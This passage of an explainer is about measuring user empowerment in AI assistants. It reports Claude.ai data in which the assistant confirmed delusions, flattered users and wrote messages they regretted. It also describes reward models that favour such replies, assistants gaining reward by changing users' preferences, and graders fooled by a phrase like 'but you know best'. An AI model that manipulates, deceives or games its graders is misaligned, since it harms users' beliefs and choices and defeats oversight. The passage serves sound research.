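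The two ideas therefore compete, and applying them to the same event can give different results. If an assistant tells a tenant that no dispute service exists, her channel capacity stays the same, but her beliefs become less accurate. If the government abolishes the service and she knows about it, she loses an option without becoming situationally disempowered. An assistant that only tried to prevent situational disempowerment would have a reason to tell its user which options she has, but no reason to give her new ones.

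### What 1.5 million conversations contained

Sharma and colleagues applied their framework to about 1.5 million randomly chosen conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, from one week in December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first filtered out conversations in which the user had malicious intentions and those with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. This left about 110,000 conversations, or 7%. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each one from "none" to "severe" on every axis.

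The ratings measure the potential for disempowerment, because a transcript seldom shows a person's values or what they did afterwards. The researchers compare this to the position of a doctor, who controls a patient's access to drugs and shapes how the patient understands their illness. That power creates the potential for disempowerment even if the doctor never misuses it. For beliefs, a "severe" rating means the assistant confirmed delusions or made up information. For value judgments and actions, it means the user systematically left moral judgments or many decisions to the assistant.

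Anthropic's summary of the study gives these approximate rates.

| Potential for distorting | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases are rare, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 that could severely distort someone's beliefs. The risk varies by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential on at least one axis, according to the paper, although the chart on Anthropic's website shows about 9.5%. The rate was roughly 5% for health and for society and culture, and under 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of conversations.

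In these conversations, Claude most often risked distorting users' beliefs by agreeing too readily with what they already thought, and second most often by claiming more precision than anyone could have. It seldom made things up outright. The most common subject was what another person was thinking or feeling. The conversations tended to escalate as users built on each confirmation. In some severe cases, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that family members or government agencies were spying on them.

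When value judgments were at risk, Claude typically judged someone's character, for example by calling a partner toxic. When actions were at risk, it most often wrote complete messages for users to send to partners or relatives. Users usually asked for these judgments and messages, and they rarely pushed back. An assistant that simply follows requests would therefore have the same problem.

The researchers also found signs that harm had occurred. Users appeared to adopt false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and to take actions that didn't reflect their values in 0.018%. Some users regretted messages they had sent, with comments such as "it wasn't me". Most users who adopted false beliefs continued to hold them. The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret following advice may not return to the chat to say so.

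Rates were also higher when users treated the assistant as an authority, were emotionally attached to it, depended on it or were personally vulnerable. Severe vulnerability appeared in about one conversation in 300. The researchers want immediate safety to take precedence over empowerment for people in an acute crisis.

### Why approval ratings are a poor guide

Claude.ai users can rate a reply with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Among more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment had a higher share of positive ratings than average on all three axes. An assistant trained directly on these ratings could therefore learn to disempower people.

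Ratings were below average where there were signs that value judgments or actions had in fact been distorted. This is partly a result of the method, because those signs often include expressions of regret, and people who regret something are unlikely to rate it highly. The figure for value judgments is especially unreliable because the researchers had no confirmed examples on which to check the classifier for them. Users who had adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

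Disempowerment potential also became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, even within the riskiest topics. The researchers can't tell whether the assistant, its users or the kind of person who leaves feedback changed.

Developers usually train a preference model to predict which of several replies people would prefer, and use its scores as the reward instead of raw ratings. To test one such model, Sharma and colleagues generated 3,600 artificial conversations and kept the 360 most likely to draw a disempowering reply. They collected 32 replies to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, then selected the reply the preference model scored highest from larger and larger sets. The share of disempowering replies among those selected barely changed as the sets grew, so the scores did little to favour or penalise such replies, even though the developers had trained the preference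 model to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones. Training with such a model would do much less damage than the raw ratings suggest, but it wouldn't make disempowering replies much rarer.

One proposal is to add empowerment to what preference models reward. But the grader used in the same work sometimes rated identical advice differently depending on whether the reply included a phrase like "but you know best". An assistant trained with this grader could learn to add the phrase without changing its advice.

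### How much the rates can support

Claude Opus 4.5's ratings of 50 conversations matched human ratings exactly 74% of the time and were within one level 96% of the time. This is good agreement for such subjective categories, but 50 conversations are too few to check a rate of 1 in 1,300. If the model wrongly rated one in 150 of the conversations that passed the filter as severe for beliefs, these errors would make up nearly two-thirds of the severe cases, and a test on 50 conversations could easily miss them. Other errors lower the count, because the filter removed about 12% of the conversations that the full rating would have classed as moderate or severe.

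A more basic limitation is that each rating covers a single conversation, so someone who asks for a verdict on her partner and then talks it over with friends gets the same rating as someone who obeys the verdict at once. The rating model also has no information about the user's values, so for value judgments it mostly measures how much the user leaves to the assistant. Someone with good reasons to defer could get a high rating, although the researchers acknowledge that deference isn't always disempowering. The study covers only Claude and uses another Claude model as the judge. The researchers published their prompts so that others can analyze other assistants the same way.

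### A reward for changing the user's mind

Errors that are tolerable in a survey become more serious when the measurement is used as a reward, because training reinforces behavior that exploits them. Even if the measurement is perfect, when the reward depends on what the user thinks, the assistant can increase it by changing what the user thinks.

Carroll and colleagues analysed this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). The usual mathematical model of an AI's decisions has one fixed reward function. Theirs has a family of them,

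R_θ(s, a, s′),

where θ represents what the person currently cares about, s is the present state, a is the AI's action and s′ is the next state. The AI's actions can change θ, so the same step can be good by the person's earlier standards and bad by her later ones.

For example, suppose an assistant recommends entertainment to a user for ten weeks. She enjoys novels and would rate each week of them 5 out of 10, for a total of 50. The assistant could instead spend the first week getting her hooked on short videos. She would rate that week 0 and each of the remaining nine weeks 9, for a total of 81, although by her original tastes a week of videos is worth only 2. An assistant that maximizes the sum of the ratings she gives each week will choose the videos.

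Judging everything by her original tastes would prevent this, since nine weeks of videos would then be worth only 18. But she might ask for help learning to enjoy opera, which she now rates 2 and might later rate 9. Judging by her original tastes would count against opera as it did against the videos, even though she asked for this change. Requiring an option to rate well under both her earlier and her later tastes would rule out opera too. Carroll and colleagues compared eight natural definitions of what an AI should aim for when preferences can change, and found that each either can allow undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

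### Removing the incentive, and the problem of teaching

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022), Farquhar, Carey and Everitt let the designer mark part of the world as delicate, meaning the agent shouldn't use it as a means to an end. The agent may still respond to the delicate part, but its reward is calculated as if its own actions had no effect on it.

In their simplest example, a person is standing on a short path. The agent can take a long path for a small reward, or push the person into the river and then take the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person. If the person's position is delicate, the agent's calculation holds that position fixed on the path even after a push, so pushing gains nothing and the agent takes the long path. In a version where the agent sometimes pushed the person by accident during training, it took the short path after such a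 push. It still adapted to where the person was, but had no incentive to move them.

In a conversation, the user's beliefs could be the delicate part. The calculation would then ignore how the lie about the deadline affected the tenant's beliefs, so the assistant would gain nothing from telling it, even though it made her more likely to recover her deposit. An assistant would also gain nothing from persuading someone to like videos.

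Teaching is a harder case because its purpose is to change beliefs. Suppose a student has a 40% chance of passing a test on fractions, and a good explanation would raise this to 80%. If all her beliefs are delicate, her chance stays at 40% in the calculation, so explaining fractions gets no reward. Doing her homework for her still gets the full reward, because a finished worksheet doesn't depend on what she understands. The method would therefore train the assistant to replace her thinking instead of improving it. For the same reason, it would favor applying to the dispute service on the tenant's behalf over telling her that the service exists.

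The designer could mark the student's trust in the assistant and her wish to keep using it as delicate, but leave her understanding of fractions open to influence. This might work for arithmetic, where the designer can list in advance what a lesson should change. It is much less clear that it would work for a conversation about whether to emigrate. Facts about visas and wages ought to affect the user's decision, but a biased selection of those facts would affect it through the same beliefs.

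For factual questions, a more promising approach is to let the assistant change the user's beliefs but reward it only when they become more accurate. The correct answer to a student's sum doesn't depend on what the assistant persuades her to think. Someone other than the assistant would have to choose the test questions, and those on matters she cares about would have to count most, or the assistant could raise her score by teaching her trivia. This approach wouldn't stop the assistant from frightening her into a true belief. It also wouldn't help with values, because there is no answer key for them.

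### What developers ask of their models

Developers have so far dealt with these problems in written guidelines. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which the company uses in training, asks for both accuracy and ownership. It says Claude should assert only what it believes to be true, express the right degree of confidence, encourage independent thinking and respect the user's right to reach her own conclusions. It also rules out white lies, empty validation and false impressions created by selective emphasis, which include those created by the true but misleading examples in the number puzzle.

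Most of these rules concern the means of influence. Claude may change someone's mind with evidence, demonstrations, sound arguments and relevant appeals to emotion, but not by exploiting psychological weaknesses. So it could teach the student fractions but not frighten them. According to the document, the boundary is sometimes unclear, and one warning sign is an attempt to influence someone in a way that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, or that would upset the person if they found out.

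Anthropic also distinguishes sincere claims from statements that both sides understand to be performances. On this view, the novelist's assistant could write a glowing blurb for a party, but it would have to give her an honest verdict if she was relying on it to decide about her job.

Under the constitution, dependence on the assistant is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, as when someone wants working code and has no interest in learning to write it. For information and advice, trust should also respond to the source's reliability. A user who accepts every answer from an assistant that is right nine times in ten will usually be right, but her trust fails this standard if she would still accept every answer if its accuracy fell to five in ten. Anthropic also worries that Claude could make people's views more alike because it talks to so many of them. Ownership would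 then fall, since people's judgments would depend less on their own values.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how its models should behave, also lists deploying models that empower developers and users among the company's goals. In its summary of an expanded edition, OpenAI says that models should help people make their own best decisions and avoid steering them with an agenda. Neither company defines empowerment as a quantity to maximise.

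OpenAI has also changed its guidelines in a way that is relevant to teaching. The first version, from 2024, included the default "Don't try to change anyone's mind", according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. Read literally, this would treat all of a user's opinions as delicate. The Decoder reports that the expanded version instead expects models to search for the truth with users and to take clear positions on issues such as disinformation.

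OpenAI describes benefiting humanity as its own goal and says its models should not pursue it autonomously, citing respect for human autonomy and intellectual freedom. The same concern applies to an assistant that maximised the accuracy of its user's beliefs, since it might keep correcting someone who had only asked for a recipe.

Rules about how an assistant may influence a user avoid rewarding it for producing a particular state of mind, but during training a person or a model must still judge whether each reply followed the rules. A human rater who has been flattered may not notice that a reply broke them, as the approval ratings on Claude.ai suggest. A model may accept a reply just because it includes a phrase like "but you know best".

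## One conversation scored under each definition

Suppose Ana has a job offer that she must answer tonight, and she asks an assistant for help. She can accept, decline or ask for another week to decide. The employer would agree to another week, but Ana doesn't know that she can ask for one. The assistant could give any of five replies:

- A: an acceptance letter, ready to send
- B: the three options and how to carry out each of them
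- C: a question about what matters to her in a job
- D: pressure to accept, with the false claim that the employer allows no extra time
- E: an answer too confused to follow

The example is invented, and nobody has measured any of its probabilities.

### Assumptions and scores

Messages with the same meaning count as one message. After A or D, Ana sends one particular message 95% of the time and one other message 5% of the time. After B she is equally likely to send any of three messages, after C any of eight, and after E any of sixteen. After any of these replies, the assistant would write whichever of eight kinds of letter she asked for.

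The outcome in the world is what she has done about the offer by midnight, and any option she chooses is certain to work. She learns about the extra week only from B. After A or D, she accepts 95% of the time and otherwise declines. After C or E, she is equally likely to accept or decline. After B, she is equally likely to choose any of the three options.

She judges whether the new job would suit her better than her present one. Half the people in her position care most about security, which favours staying, and half care most about independence, which favours moving. Their judgment agrees with their priority 90% of the time after B, 95% after C and 80% after E. After A or D, their judgment is unrelated to their priority. If judgments agree with priorities with probability p, the mutual information between the two is 1 bit minus the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p.

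| What the score measures (in bits) | A: letter | B: options | C: question | D: pressure | E: confusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her next message | 0.29 | 1.58 | 3 | 0.29 | 4 |
| Replies she can still obtain | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| World, available options | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| World, known options | 1 | 1.58 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| World, options as taken | 0.29 | 1.58 | 1 | 0.29 | 1 |
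| Judgment tracking her values | 0 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.28 |

### Why the winner changes

Reply E ranks first for the next message only because people can respond to nonsense in many ways. Reply B ranks first for known options because it is the only one that tells Ana about the extra week. It also ranks first for options taken because she then asks for the extra week a third of the time. Reply C ranks first for judgment because thinking about what matters to her brings Ana's conclusion closer to her priorities. The replies tie in the other two rows because none of them changes what she could physically do or what the assistant would write on request.

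A low score for judgment can have two causes, which Ruiz-Serra and colleagues separate in their analysis of how much behaviour reveals about a goal. After A, people with different priorities behave alike, so their behaviour reveals nothing about their priorities. After E, they behave differently on average, but mistakes make the difference harder to detect. A clearer explanation would raise E's score, but A's would stay at zero unless the letter led people with different priorities to different conclusions.

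A and D score the same in every row, although A is honest and D contains a lie. Ana didn't know about the extra week, so the lie doesn't remove anything these scores measure. A measure of accuracy would distinguish the two. If Ana initially thought there was a 5% chance that the employer would allow more time, her surprise on learning the truth would be 4.32 bits. It would rise to 6.64 bits if D lowered her estimate to 1%, and fall to 0.01 bits if B raised it to 99%. The rating scale in *Who's in Charge?* would probably distinguish A from D too, since D makes something up. That study is also concerned with letters like A. Professional and career decisions were the second most common subject, after personal relationships, where Claude risked distorting users' actions.

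Disagreement like that between the rows also appears in randomly generated environments. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 1,000 of these and checked how often different measures were highest in the same one of 50 situations. Channel capacity and the information that outcomes reveal about a person's goal agreed in 57.8% of environments. That information has a guaranteed minimum, which can be calculated from how reliably people attain their goals. (For two goals attained 90% of the time, the minimum is 0.53 bits, the same as B's score for judgment, because both use the same formula.) The information and its guaranteed minimum agreed in only 41.8% of environments.

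These disagreements were usually mild in the simulations. On average, the situation with the highest guaranteed minimum ranked at the 96th percentile for the information itself. Ana's scores differ more because they measure different outcomes, whereas all the measures in the simulations used the same outcomes.

### If Ana already knows, or the horizon is longer

Now suppose Ana knew about the extra week before she wrote to the assistant. After C or E, she is equally likely to do any of the three things. She believes the false claim in D, and everything else stays the same.

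B no longer leads. With known options, A, B, C and E all score 1.58 bits and D scores 1, so the lie in D, which previously carried no penalty, now lowers the assistant's score by 0.58 bits. With options taken, B, C and E tie. The value of B and the penalty for D therefore depend on what Ana already knew, which may not be clear from her message to the assistant.

Suppose again that she doesn't know about the extra week, but define the outcome as which job she has a month from now. The extra week is then no longer a separate result, because at the end of it she still has to accept or decline. Every reply scores 1 bit under both available options and known options, so the assistant gains nothing by telling her about the week. Under options taken, B falls to 0.67 bits, below C and E, because a third of the time she asks for the week, and her choice tonight then doesn't determine which job she'll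 have. If the score also counts her decision next week, discounted by 1% a day, B rises to 0.98 bits.

Scoring over several years can even favour putting pressure on Ana. Suppose the new job leads to eight later posts and her present job to only two. Ana is equally likely to pick each of the posts she can reach, and the score counts all her choices without discounting later ones. A and D now rank first, because they push her towards the job that leads to more posts, whether or not it suits her.

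| Version (scores in bits) | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana already knows; known options | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1 | 1.58 |
| Ana already knows; options taken | 0.29 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 0.29 | 1.58 |
| Job after a month; options taken | 0.29 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.29 | 1 |
| Post after some years; options taken | 3.19 | 3 | 3 | 3.19 | 3 |

A score based on goals can reflect the value of the extra week if the goals describe what people want from a job. Suppose the possible goals are security and independence, and Ana isn't sure which job offers more of which. Tonight she would pick the right job for either goal 70% of the time, and after a week of asking around, 95% of the time. Under Heitzig and Potham's formula for individual power, with ζ = 2, she has −0.03 bits tonight and 0.85 bits if she knows about the week and uses it. This puts B back in first place, but only because the designer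 knew which goals to list.

### The data each score requires

To use any of these scores, a designer would have to replace the invented probabilities with estimates from real data.

| Score | What the designer would need |
|---|---|
| Her next message | Transcripts, and a language model that predicts what users write |
| Replies she can still obtain | Many test requests sent to the assistant |
| World, available options | A model of how employers respond, or records of what happened |
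| World, known options | The same, plus what Ana knows |
| World, options as taken | Records of what many people like Ana did after each reply |
| Judgment tracking her values | Her own account of her values beforehand and her judgment afterwards |

The next message is the easiest to score. Ellis and colleagues needed only finished text and a language model to train their coding assistant. But Ana's transcript contains her response to just one reply. A language model would have to write her responses to the other four, and the scores would then depend on how varied that model's messages are. The score for options taken has the same problem, because Song and colleagues' estimator could calculate it only if the logs included Ana's answer to the employer.

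A program can send the requests needed to measure which replies a user can obtain, so the measurement doesn't require real users. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) similarly uses requests from simulated users to rate how well assistants support human agency. In one of its tests, the user, typically a student, wants guidance on a question without being given the answer. An assistant scores highly if it gives real help without giving the answer away. A test like this would probably favour C over A, but it rates the assistant's behaviour, so a designer couldn't simply add the result to a score in bits.

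Estimating effects in the world requires either following up with users or modeling what happens to them. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports an experiment that gave randomly chosen patients access to a chatbot and then looked at how their medical care went. Only 17% of the patients with access used it, and the estimated effects on those who did were about five times as large as the average over everyone with access. All else being equal, an experiment with 17% take-up needs about 35 times as many people to detect an effect as one in which everybody uses the chatbot.

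Follow-up data can also be hard to interpret. Patients with access to the chatbot were less satisfied and less inclined to follow medical advice. They may have been exercising more of their own judgment, or the chatbot may have made them needlessly suspicious. The experiment also compared access with no access, whereas comparing Ana's five replies would require assigning them at random, and nobody should assign D to a person with a real job offer.

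Using a world model avoids such experiments, but the model has to include Ana. Heitzig and Potham sketch a model of people who act partly from habit and partly by deliberate choice, and whose reliability in choosing, β, can vary with the situation. Suppose pressure from D lowers Ana's β from 5 to 1, so that she picks the option she wants 73% of the time instead of 99%. Her individual power over the two options she knows about would fall from 0.98 bits to 0.10, and D would score far below C, although both leave her with the same two options. Heitzig and Potham suggest estimating β from observations and cite research that classifies mental workload from brain recordings, which a chat assistant doesn't have.

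Scoring judgment requires the most from users. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) studied whether personalised language models change how people relate to AI. Its 992 participants first filled in a survey about themselves, which typically took 26 minutes. They then discussed relationship advice with a model for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days, and answered more questions after every session. The team aimed for 380 people in each group to detect a difference of 0.30 standard deviations. With groups of that size, comparing Ana's five replies would take 1,900 people with similar job offers.

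Akbulut and colleagues also found that repeated use did more than personalisation to change how competent, useful and close the model seemed. Without a comparison group, a designer might have credited these changes to personalisation. Similarly, if Ana's judgment matched her values better at the end of the evening than at the start, the reason might be C's question or three hours of thinking.

People can at least report whether they followed advice. In a study by Luettgau and colleagues, which the same paper describes, people reported following an AI's advice on matters such as health, careers and relationships after talking with it for 20 minutes. Approval is a less reliable guide, because users of Claude.ai rated potentially disempowering conversations above average.

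### Adding the scores together

Since each score favours a different reply, a designer might combine several of them, most simply as a weighted sum. If known options and judgment have equal weight, B scores 2.12 bits and C scores 1.71. C scores higher than B only if judgment has more than 3.2 times the weight of known options.

Adding the next message to this sum with a weight v makes the result much more sensitive. B scores highest if v is below 0.28, C if it is between 0.28 and 0.44, and E if it is higher. With equal weights on all three, the assistant would give Ana the confused answer. All the scores are in bits, but a bit of variety in her next message isn't worth as much to her as a bit of agreement between her judgment and her values.

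Dividing each score by the highest in its row would put the scores on a common scale. C then wins, with a total of 2.38 to B's 2.14 and E's 2.02. But the result depends on which replies are being compared. The designer might add a sixth reply so baffling that Ana could send any of about a million messages and her judgment no longer follows her values at all. The highest score for the next message would rise from 4 bits to about 20, so differences between the original replies on that score would hardly count. B would then beat C by 1.82 to 1.78.

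A second term is easier to justify when it corrects a known defect in the first. Mutual information stays the same when an interface swaps its results, as it did with the tenant's letters. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues report that Reddy, Levine and Dragan therefore also rewarded the information that situations carry about people's commands, assuming that people give noisier commands when the controls are unintuitive. In Ana's case, the defect is that A and D score the same. We can correct this by adding the reduction in her surprise about the extra week to the score for known options. B then stays first with 5.89 bits, D drops to last with −1.32, and the other three stay at 1.

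### Setting a floor under one score

Another approach is to raise one score while keeping another above a minimum. The designer doesn't have to decide how much of one score to trade for the other, but still has to choose the minimum. The table gives the result for Ana's original scores.

| Score to raise | Minimum to respect | Reply chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Next message | Judgment at least 0.25 | E |
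| Next message | Judgment at least 0.5 | C |
| Next message | Known options at least 1.5 | B |
| Judgment | Known options at least 1 | C |
| Judgment | Known options at least 1.5 | B |
| Known options | Judgment at least 0.5 | B |
| Known options | Judgment at least 0.6 | C |

A floor can make even a bad score fairly harmless. The next message is the worst guide when used alone, but it leads to C when combined with a high enough floor on judgment. The choice of C then depends almost entirely on the floor, and the designer still has to measure judgment.

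If the designer requires at least 1.5 bits for known options and 0.6 for judgment, no reply on the list qualifies, partly because the list omits a reply that explains the three options and then asks what matters to Ana. If the question still worked as well as it does in C, that reply would score 1.58 for known options and 0.71 for judgment. It would meet both requirements and have the highest weighted sum of the two scores, whatever the weights.

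### Power as a limit on other aims

Heitzig and Potham mainly study an assistant that raises human power, but they also allow for power as a constraint on an assistant with another aim. In one version, the assistant works out what its current user wants and helps with that, provided that people's total power doesn't decrease in the long run. With Ana as the only person affected and the formula's adjustable exponents set to 1, the rule allows a reply only if

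the discounted average of 2^(−future power) ≤ 2^(−present power).

Before the assistant replies, Ana knows two options and has 1 bit of power, so the right-hand side is 0.5. If she has nothing left to decide after answering the employer, she has zero bits, and each later moment contributes 1 to the average. The average therefore exceeds 0.5 whichever reply she gets, so the rule forbids all five replies. Asking for another week only postpones the loss of power. Heitzig and Potham warn that a constraint on power might make the problem infeasible, and any decision with a deadline could have this effect.

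A more workable rule would compare each reply with what would have happened if the assistant had not answered, because the offer expires tonight either way. Suppose the assistant infers that Ana probably wants to accept and picks the permitted reply that gets this done soonest. If the rule is that her known options must not fall below the 1 bit she would have had without a reply, all five replies pass and the assistant sends A. D passes because the rule protects only the options Ana already knew about. It would fail if she had known about the extra week.

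Applying the constraint to options taken changes the result. Yang and colleagues treat a fall in effective empowerment as a sign that a person has lost agency. Without a reply, Ana would be equally likely to accept or decline, so her score is 1 bit. A and D reduce it to 0.29 bits, so the constraint excludes them and the assistant gives B, which at least explains how to accept. The constraint would allow the letter if Ana had already made up her mind and asked for it, because her score would have been low before the reply too. Options taken is therefore more useful as a constraint than as something to maximise.

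Constraints can also rule out a reply completely, which a preference for high scores can't do. In their main proposal, Heitzig and Potham have the robot choose each action with a probability proportional to 2^(β × score), where β now describes the robot. If the score is Ana's known options and β is 1, the assistant gives B 27% of the time and each of the other replies, including the lie (D), 18% of the time. With β = 10, it gives B 94% of the time and still lies 1.6% of the time. A rule against false statements would exclude D whatever the value of β.

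One version of their objective gives more weight to more likely goals, and the assistant learns these weights. Suppose it has learned that people in Ana's position ask for more time in only 5% of cases, and it weights that goal accordingly. The gain from telling her about the extra week then falls from 0.58 bits to 0.07 bits. But people may ask so rarely because, like Ana, they don't know they can, and an assistant that stopped mentioning the option would leave them unaware of it.
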